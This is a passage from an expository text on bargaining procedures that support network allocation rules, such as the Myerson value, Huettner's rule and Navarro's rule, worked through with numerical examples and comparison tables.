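On a triangle, Huettner uses this identity to show that his rule exists. Component efficiency and balance on two of the links already determine all three payoffs, so balance on the third link has to be proved. The right side of the identity is zero because it refers only to smaller networks, where the rule is balanced by induction. The first two terms on the left are also zero, so the third must be zero and the third link is balanced. Huettner proves a longer version of the identity for cycles of any length.

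We now apply the identity to players 1, 4 and 3, where players 1 and 3 are not linked. The right side contains the imbalance between players 1 and 3 after player 4 has left. They are then in different components, but player 1 can still reduce player 3's payoff by the whole unit by withdrawing. Component efficiency prevents player 3 from transferring anything to player 1 in return, so this imbalance is 1, and it carries over to the original network. Without externalities it would be zero, because players in separate components could not affect each other's payoffs. Therefore, no component-efficient rule can balance contributions between all connected players when there are externalities.

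### What the procedure balances

With externalities, the components must bargain separately even if nobody discounts the future. Suppose the only link is 1–2 and player 3 is isolated, but all three bargain together over player 3's unit. If any of them left, the remaining two would have nothing to share, so each would expect 1/3. Players 1 and 2 would then receive payments from player 3, even though neither is linked to player 3.

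Each component C bargains over w(C, g), with a proposer drawn from its c members. If the proposer's offer fails, then with probability 1 − ρ they lose all their links and get 0. Such an exit may change what every component can earn, so we assume that nobody is paid until all components have agreed, and that an exit cancels any earlier agreement.

Let a_i(g) be player i's expected payoff in a stationary equilibrium in which all offers succeed. A responder j receives ρ a_j(g) + (1 − ρ) a_j(g − i) when player i proposes, and averaging over proposers as before gives

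a_i(g) = (1/c) [ w(C, g) − Σ a_j(g − i) + Σ a_i(g − j) ],

where both sums run over the other members j of C. The proposer has no reason to want a refusal if w(C, g) is at least as large as the first sum, which is what the others in C would earn without player i. All the examples below meet this condition, in the original network and after any exits.

Since the payoffs in C add up to w(C, g), we can rearrange the equation as

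Σ [ a_i(g) − a_i(g − j) ] = Σ [ a_j(g) − a_j(g − i) ].

The left side is what the other members of the component contribute to player i, and the right side is what player i contributes to them. The procedure therefore equates contributions on average over the component, whereas Huettner's rule equates them on each link.

Without externalities, equal totals for every player and every active set imply equal contributions for every pair. The two conditions also give the same payoffs on a complete network of any size, where every pair has a link. With three players, they agree on every network. On a three-player path, once the middle player withdraws, no links remain, so neither end player's withdrawal can affect the other. The identity above then makes their contributions balance.

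With four players, the two conditions can lead to different payoffs. On the network with links 1–2, 1–4 and 3–4, player 3 would have the whole unit if player 4 left, and any other exit would leave the remaining players in the component with nothing. The equation gives

- players 1 and 2: (1 − 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4 each,
- player 3: (1 − 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2,
- player 4: (1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0.

This counterexample shows that the procedure, in this form, is not a bargaining foundation for Huettner's rule, because his rule gives (0, 0, 1, 0) on the same network. The table compares the three sets of payoffs when player 3's component earns 1 if players 1 and 2 are connected.

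| Links | Navarro's rule | Huettner's rule | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 1–2, 1–4 and 3–4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0 |

In the last row, players 1 and 2 benefit because player 3 must answer their offers. When player 1 proposes at ρ = 0.9, player 3 accepts 0.45, less than the expected 0.5, because player 1's exit would leave player 3 with nothing. When player 4 proposes, player 3 insists on 0.55, because player 4's exit would leave player 3 alone with the whole unit. Under Huettner's rule, only player 4 can bargain directly with player 3, and player 4 cannot threaten player 3.

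In total, player 1 contributes 3/4 to the others and receives 3/4 from them, but contributes 1/2 to player 3 and receives only 1/4 in return. Contributions do not balance even on link 1–4, where player 4 contributes 1/4 to player 1 and receives nothing in return.

Huettner's rule and the procedure both give the equal division in the second row, but that division may not hold if players can walk away. With links 1–2 and 1–3, player 3 expects 1/3 from bargaining but could get the whole unit by dropping link 1–3 first. The procedure excludes this because players leave only by chance and get 0 when they do. That rule mattered little in superadditive games without externalities, where nobody could do better alone. Here it determines the payoffs, which would be (0, 0, 1), as under Navarro's rule, if player 3 could leave at will and keep what a player without links earns.

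The results also depend on what players do after they leave, since their links can now affect those who remain. The procedure assumes that departed players have no links. On a complete network, each player therefore gets the Shapley value of the game in which a group earns what it could if everyone else were isolated. Casajus and colleagues, who study games with externalities but no network, instead average over the cases where a removed player stays alone or joins one of the groups outside the coalition. Balanced contributions then lead to a different extension of the Shapley value.

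A group's expectations about the links among outsiders can change the payoffs, as an example from Navarro's 2008 paper, which extends Jackson's flexible rule to externalities, shows. Any two linked players earn 1, and all three together can also earn 1, but player 2 loses 1 if players 1 and 3 link without player 2. If a group expects outsiders to have no links, player 2's loss is not counted and each player gets 1/3. If it expects the outsiders to be linked, the payoffs are (1/2, 0, 1/2). The procedure with flexible links gives the equal split because players who have left stay alone.

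Huettner leaves open whether any bargaining procedure leads to his rule. He notes that existing bidding mechanisms let every player in a component become the proposer, and so rely on balanced contributions between all connected players. He suggests studying negotiations that follow the branches of a tree. In the four-player example, such a procedure would have to stop player 1 from using the threat of leaving to obtain anything from player 3 through player 4.

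## Other bargaining rules on networks

Other economists have changed Hart and Mas-Colell's rules about who proposes, who must accept an offer and what happens after a refusal. Some of the resulting procedures still lead to the Myerson value, and several do so in every play, not only on average. Others lead to different payoffs, even in games where the Myerson value does not depend on a player's position. Most of the differences appear in the majority game with links 1–2 and 2–3, where the Myerson value is (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

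### Bidding for the right to propose

At ρ = 0, player 2 gets the whole unit on this path as proposer but only half when someone else proposes. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2001), in *Bidding for the surplus*, remove this luck by letting the players bid to be the proposer. Each round of their procedure has four steps.

1. Each active player i names a bid b_ij for every other active player j. This is the amount that i will pay j if i becomes the proposer. A bid can be negative, in which case j pays i.
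2. A player's net bid is the sum of the bids they made minus the sum of the bids others made to them. The player with the highest net bid becomes the proposer and pays the bids at once. A random draw settles ties.
3. The proposer offers each of the others a further payment.
4. The others answer in turn. If they all accept, the proposer collects the group's worth and pays what was offered. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves and receives what they can earn alone, and the others start again at step 1.

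Suppose the players who remain after an exit expect their Myerson values μ. If player i wins, the lowest acceptable offers leave i with v^g(S) − v^g(S\i), minus the bids. If player j wins, player i gets μ_i(S\j) + b_ji. Adding player i's payoffs over all s possible winners gives

v^g(S) − v^g(S\i) + Σ_{j≠i} μ_i(S\j) − B_i,

where B_i is player i's net bid.

In equilibrium, every net bid is zero. Net bids always sum to zero because each bid is added once and subtracted once, and they must be equal because otherwise a player with the highest net bid could pay slightly less in total without changing who might win. When everyone is tied, player i can decide who wins by changing one bid slightly, so player i must be indifferent between the possible winners. Player i's payoff is therefore the same whichever of the s players wins, and it equals 1/s times the sum above with B_i = 0. This is the recursion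 for the Myerson value.

It follows that b_ij = μ_j(S) − μ_j(S\i), so player i's bid to player j is i's contribution to j's value. On the path, player 1 bids 1/6 to player 2 and −1/3 to player 3. Player 2 bids 1/6 to each end player, and player 3's bids mirror player 1's. If player 1 wins, player 1 later offers 1/2 to each of the others and keeps only the 1/3 received from player 3 minus the 1/6 paid to player 2. If player 2 wins, player 2 pays out 1/3 in bids and takes the whole unit. The final payoffs are (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) in both cases. The offers are the same as in Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure at ρ = 0, and each bid equals the recipient's value minus the offer.

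This foundation is stronger in two ways. The outcome is the Myerson value no matter who proposes, and the result does not assume stationary strategies, because every refusal removes a player, so the game must end. The result requires v^g(S) to be at least v^g(S\i) + v({i}). This condition, called zero-monotonicity, holds on every network if v is superadditive. A modified version covers games without this property by letting the players form separate groups.

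This certainty requires more demanding rules. Players must pay their bids before there is anything to share, and a negative bid obliges someone else to pay. If player 1 asked player 3 for much more than 1/3, the demand would lower player 1's net bid and someone else would win, but player 3 cannot refuse to pay. Such rules are easier to imagine in an auction with an organiser than in an informal negotiation.

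Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, compare chance and bidding as ways to set the order of moves. Players must choose one of several alternatives. Each player in turn sets a price on every alternative for the next player, who may cancel all earlier prices, and the last player makes the choice. As in Winter's game, each player ends up with their marginal contribution to those who move later. Suppose one alternative is worth 10 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, and the other is worth 0 to player 1 and 6 to player 2. The first is the better choice, with a total of 14. The payoffs are 8 and 6 if player 1 moves first, and 10 and 4 if player 2 does. A random order gives the Shapley value of 9 and 5 on average, whereas bidding over the order gives these amounts in every equilibrium.

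### Bidding on networks

Applying the bidding procedure to v^g yields the Myerson value when worth depends only on who is connected. Slikker extended the approach to Jackson and Wolinsky's setting, in which worth depends on the links themselves. His mechanism yields the Myerson value provided that adding links never lowers worth. Otherwise, the payoffs are the Myerson value of a modified problem, in which each network is worth as much as the best network it contains. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure gives these same payoffs when the proposer may drop links.

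Slikker's other two mechanisms lead to the position value and the component-wise egalitarian solution. The position value, like Jackson's link-based rule, first divides the worth among the links. In the majority game on the path, it gives (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), while the component-wise egalitarian solution gives each player 1/3. Bidding for a role is therefore not enough by itself to produce the Myerson value.

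In another paper called *Bidding for the surplus*, Mutuswami, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2006) let the winner also decide which links to form. Navarro and Perea describe the result as the Myerson value for network-dependent worths. But if the winner can use any links, each group's bargaining power depends on the best network it could form, so the payoffs are those of the earlier procedure with flexible links, which can differ from the Myerson value.

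### Letting a rejected proposer return

One objection to Hart and Mas-Colell's exit rule was that a rejected proposer might make another offer. *Reject and renegotiate* (Ju 2012) adds this possibility to the bidding procedure. A rejected proposer waits while the others choose a new proposer and try to agree. If several proposals fail, the first rejected proposer may unite the other rejected players and then make an offer to the group that has reached agreement.

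The outcome is still the Shapley value after this change. In the earlier game, three players can earn 100 together, and players 2 and 3 can earn 60 without player 1. A successful offer leaves player 1 with 40, before the bids are counted. If player 1 asks for too much by mistake and the others refuse, they can agree between themselves, and player 1 can then bring about full cooperation by offering their proposer 60. Player 1 again keeps 40. The result depends on how much the others could earn if player 1 stayed out, and does not require a refusal to destroy any of the gains.

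Ju's theorem assumes that separate groups always earn strictly more by joining. This fails in v^g whenever a link is missing, since two unlinked players earn nothing extra as a pair. Extending the result to networks would therefore need an additional argument about ties.

Who makes the new offer also matters. Ju and Wettstein (2025), in *Bidding with Coalitional Externalities*, vary who does so in games where a group's worth depends on how outsiders organise. Without such externalities, their results are easy to apply to the worths on the path.

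- If the rejected proposer makes the new offer, the payoffs are (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).
- If the remaining players' proposer makes it, everyone gets 1/3.
- If these two players bid for the right to make it, the payoffs are (1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

When the other side makes the offer, a rejected player gets only what they could earn alone. Player 2 then cannot use their marginal contribution of 1 as an effective threat, because the end players would keep the whole gain from bringing player 2 back.

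With externalities, the rejected proposer's offer leads to a value calculated as if all outsiders were separate, much as departed players were earlier assumed to have no links. A fourth mechanism lets the rejected players unite and leads to a value calculated as if the outsiders formed one group. All four mechanisms produce their values in every play. But Ju and Wettstein attach worth to groupings of players, so two networks that connect the same people are equivalent in their model.

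### Negotiating one link at a time

In all these bidding procedures, players 1 and 3 must still respond to each other, although they have no link. Noemí Navarro and Andrés Perea avoid this in *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value* by having only linked players negotiate with each other. Each linked pair negotiates over the difference between their final payoffs. The links come up in a fixed order, starting from the outside of the network, so that the remaining links are always connected.

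At each link, both players name a price. The player who names the higher price proposes a difference between their two payoffs. If the other player refuses, the proposer pays the price, the link disappears, earlier agreements lapse, and bargaining starts again on the remaining network. Once all remaining links have an agreement, the agreed differences and the worth of each component determine everyone's payoff.

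Suppose players 1 and 2 on the path have agreed that player 2 will get 1/2 more than player 1. If the negotiation between players 2 and 3 then failed, players 1 and 2 would share the unit equally and player 3 would get nothing. When the price is p, a responder can refuse and receive p on top of this fallback payoff. Player 2 therefore needs 1/2 + p and player 3 needs p. Player 1 gets 1/2 less than player 2, which is also p. The three payoffs must add to 1, so 3p + 1/2 = 1 and p = 1/6.

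A player who named more than 1/6 would have to offer the other player more to avoid a refusal. A player who named less would let the other propose, and the payoffs would be the same. The price therefore equals each player's gain from the link, and nobody pays it in equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 settle on payoffs that differ by 1/2 for the same reason, since they would get 0 and 1/2 without their link. Here the threat is the loss of a single link, so the bargaining produces Myerson's fairness condition directly.

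The theorem requires a strictly convex game and a network without cycles, so it does not cover the majority game, and the payoffs (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) come only from the calculation above. In that game, player 1 would get 1/2 if link 2–3 failed, and could make it fail by agreeing on equal payoffs with player 2, because players 2 and 3 would then have nothing to gain from their link. Player 2 prevents this by naming a price of 1/6 in the first negotiation, after which neither player can leave the other with less than an equal gain. In a strictly convex game on a network without cycles, every player gains from every link, so nobody wants a later negotiation to fail. The theorem also needs tie-breaking rules, such as one that makes an indifferent responder accept.

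Navarro and Perea published a simpler version in 2013, in which the two players at a link bargain over their shares of what their component earns. Its condition is on links instead of players, and requires each link to add more when its component has more links. The majority game on the path fails this condition too, since the first link adds 1 and the second adds nothing. If all three players together earned 3 and each pair still earned 1, the second link would add 2. Both versions would then apply, and the Myerson value would be (5/6, 4/3, 5/6).

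The later version extends the result to networks with cycles only where the links themselves create worth, for example when firms reduce their costs through each new collaboration. If worth depends only on who is connected, a link that completes a cycle adds nothing, so the condition fails whenever the earlier links were useful.

### Pairs whose agreements affect others

A pair may also choose what to do together, and its choice may affect people outside the pair. Catherine de Fontenay and Joshua Gans studied this case in a model where linked players negotiate in pairs and a lasting breakdown removes the link between them. They showed that in one equilibrium the players divide the total much as the Myerson value would, but the total may be smaller than they could have achieved together.

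For example, suppose player 2 is a supplier who sells through retailers 1 and 3. The retail price is 12 minus the total quantity, and production costs nothing. With one retailer, the most profitable quantity is 6, which earns 36. With two, each supplier-retailer pair chooses its own quantity, taking the other pair's as given. Each pair sells 4 units at a price of 4, so total profit falls to 32.

If either link broke, the remaining pair would again earn 36 and split it equally. Since each link must benefit its two players equally, the supplier gets about 22.7 and each retailer about 4.7. If all three could agree on the quantities, they would earn 36, and the Myerson value would give the supplier 24 and each retailer 6. Without that agreement, the same sharing rule gives each player 4/3 less.

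This kind of bargaining supports Navarro's rule for networks with externalities, which also requires equal gains from each link. But de Fontenay and Gans proved only that an equilibrium with this division exists, so the prediction also depends on what each pair believes about agreements it cannot observe.

| Procedure | Who must accept | What a refusal can remove | Conditions | Where the value appears |
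|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell | All active players | The proposer | v^g monotone, stationary strategies | On average |
| Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein | All active players | The proposer | v^g zero-monotonic | In every play |
| Navarro and Perea, 2001 | One neighbour | One link | v strictly convex, no cycles | In every play |
| De Fontenay and Gans | One neighbour | One link | Allows externalities | In one equilibrium |

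### Choosing a smaller group

Every procedure in the table is designed to include all connected players. In Okada's (1996) *A noncooperative coalitional bargaining game with random proposers*, a randomly drawn proposer chooses both a group and a division of its worth. If the group's members agree, they leave with that worth and the others continue bargaining without them. If a member refuses, the only consequence is delay.

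On the path, player 2 and either end player can reach an agreement without the third player. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected payoffs are (0.08, 0.84, 0.08). As the players become more patient, these payoffs approach (0, 1, 0), the division in the core. With all three links, each player's expected payoff is 1/3, the Shapley value, but no agreement comes close to this division because two players share the unit and the third gets nothing.

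Okada's rules differ from Hart and Mas-Colell's in two ways, since the proposer chooses the group and nobody leaves after a refusal. To see which difference matters here, we can let the proposer choose the group but keep Hart and Mas-Colell's other rules, with ρ = 0.9. The expected payoffs on the path become (1/15, 13/15, 1/15). Player 2 offers one end player 0.06 and keeps 0.94, while an end player who proposes must give player 2 0.83 and keeps 0.17. As ρ approaches 1, player 2 again gets everything. Letting the proposer leave someone out is therefore enough to move the outcome from the Myerson value to the core.

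The absence of exits matters in games where proposers gain nothing by excluding players. If patient players all expect an equal share of v(N), a proposer prefers to include everyone as long as no smaller group earns more per member. In the game where each pair earns 1 and all three players earn 3, each player on the path then gets about 1. The Myerson value would give player 2, who is in the middle, 4/3, but player 2 cannot threaten to leave if refusals only cause delay.

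### Buying out neighbours

Lee's *Multilateral Bargaining in Networks* (2018) combines the proposer's choice of group with Gul's idea that players can buy each other out. A randomly chosen proposer can make offers only to neighbours. Those who accept take their money and leave, and the buyer takes over their links and their chances of proposing. One unit of value is created only when a single player has bought out everyone else. With three connected players, the Myerson value of this game again gives each player 1/3.

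On a path with equal chances of proposing and a discount factor of 0.95, player 2, in the middle, expects about 0.91 and the end players expect nothing. If player 1 bought player 2's position, the price would be at least 0.95 × 0.91, or about 0.86. But players 1 and 3 would then be ordinary neighbours, so the advantage of being in the middle would disappear. Player 1 would have two thirds of the chances to propose, worth only 0.95 × 2/3, or about 0.63. The end players therefore make no offers and wait for player 2, who buys them both out for nothing.

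This waiting reduces the total payoff to about 0.91, compared with 0.97 if every proposer bought out all their neighbours. Lee proved that an efficient stationary equilibrium exists for all discount factors only if the network is complete or a single circle. Buying out neighbours leaves a complete network complete and turns a circle into a smaller circle, so nobody can gain a better position by excluding someone. With equal chances of proposing, the payoffs in these efficient equilibria approach the Myerson value as players become patient.

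An extra link can then make the group worse off. Four players in a circle need exactly two periods to finish, for a total payoff of 0.95. If we add a link between players 1 and 3, each of them could buy out everyone at once, but instead one buys out the other and becomes the only connection between players 2 and 4, who stop making offers. The total falls to about 0.93. As the discount factor approaches 1, players 1 and 3 get 5/12 each and the other two get 1/12 each, while the Myerson value is still 1/4 for everyone.

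The difference arises because players can buy out only their neighbours. If they could buy out anyone, the network would in effect be complete and their payoffs would be equal. Lee suggests using the limiting payoffs to measure power in a network, which makes sense if an intermediary can acquire other people's connections. But the results depend on what a buyer acquires. If buyers cannot acquire other players' chances of proposing, bargaining is efficient for all discount factors only if the network is complete. In one equilibrium on a four-player circle, the payoffs then approach 1/3 for two players and 1/6 for the others, although all four positions are identical.

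### Random matches and new arrivals

*Bargaining in Stationary Networks* (Manea, 2011) models a market in which one link is chosen at random in each period, and one of its two players is chosen at random to make an offer. Every link is worth 1 to the pair. Players who agree leave the market, and new players immediately take their places. The model suits a housing or labour market, where similar buyers and sellers keep arriving.

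On the path, patient players at the ends get 1/3 each and the one in the middle gets 2/3. Let a and b be the expected payoffs of an end player and the middle player. On either link, whichever player proposes earns an extra 1 − δa − δb, the amount left after both receive the value of waiting. The middle player has twice as many links and so twice as many chances to earn this extra amount, so b = 2a. The extra amount shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1, so a + b approaches 1.

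Player 2's payoff of 2/3 matches the Myerson value in the majority game, but the payoffs here add up to 4/3 rather than 1, because an end player who misses one agreement can wait for the next middle player. The payoffs also violate fairness, since player 3 would lose 1/3 and player 2 only 1/6 if link 2–3 disappeared.

For larger networks, Manea considers sets of players with no links to one another and picks one with the lowest ratio of partners to players. If the set has m players and l partners, each player in it gets l/(l + m) and each partner gets m/(l + m). Manea then removes these players and their partners and repeats the search. When no such set has fewer partners than members, everyone left gets 1/2.

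Consider five players with links 1–3, 1–4, 1–5 and 2–5. Players 3 and 4 can trade only with player 1, so they get 1/3 each and player 1 gets 2/3. Players 2 and 5 get 1/2 each. If players 1 and 5 meet, they do not trade, because together they can expect more than one unit from their other partners. Adding link 2–4 gives player 4 an alternative to player 1. Players 1 and 2 together now face three players who need them, so they get 3/5 each and the other three get 2/5 each. Player 2 gains 1/10 from the new link, and player 4 gains 1/15.

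These payoffs hold in every subgame perfect equilibrium, so Manea does not need to assume stationary strategies. The model differs most clearly from Myerson's in that departing players are replaced, so there is no fixed group and no fixed worth to divide. Removing that rule would still not give the Myerson value. If the first pair on the path to agree were not replaced, the other end player would get nothing, and the payoffs would approach (0, 1, 0), as they do when a proposer can choose a smaller group.
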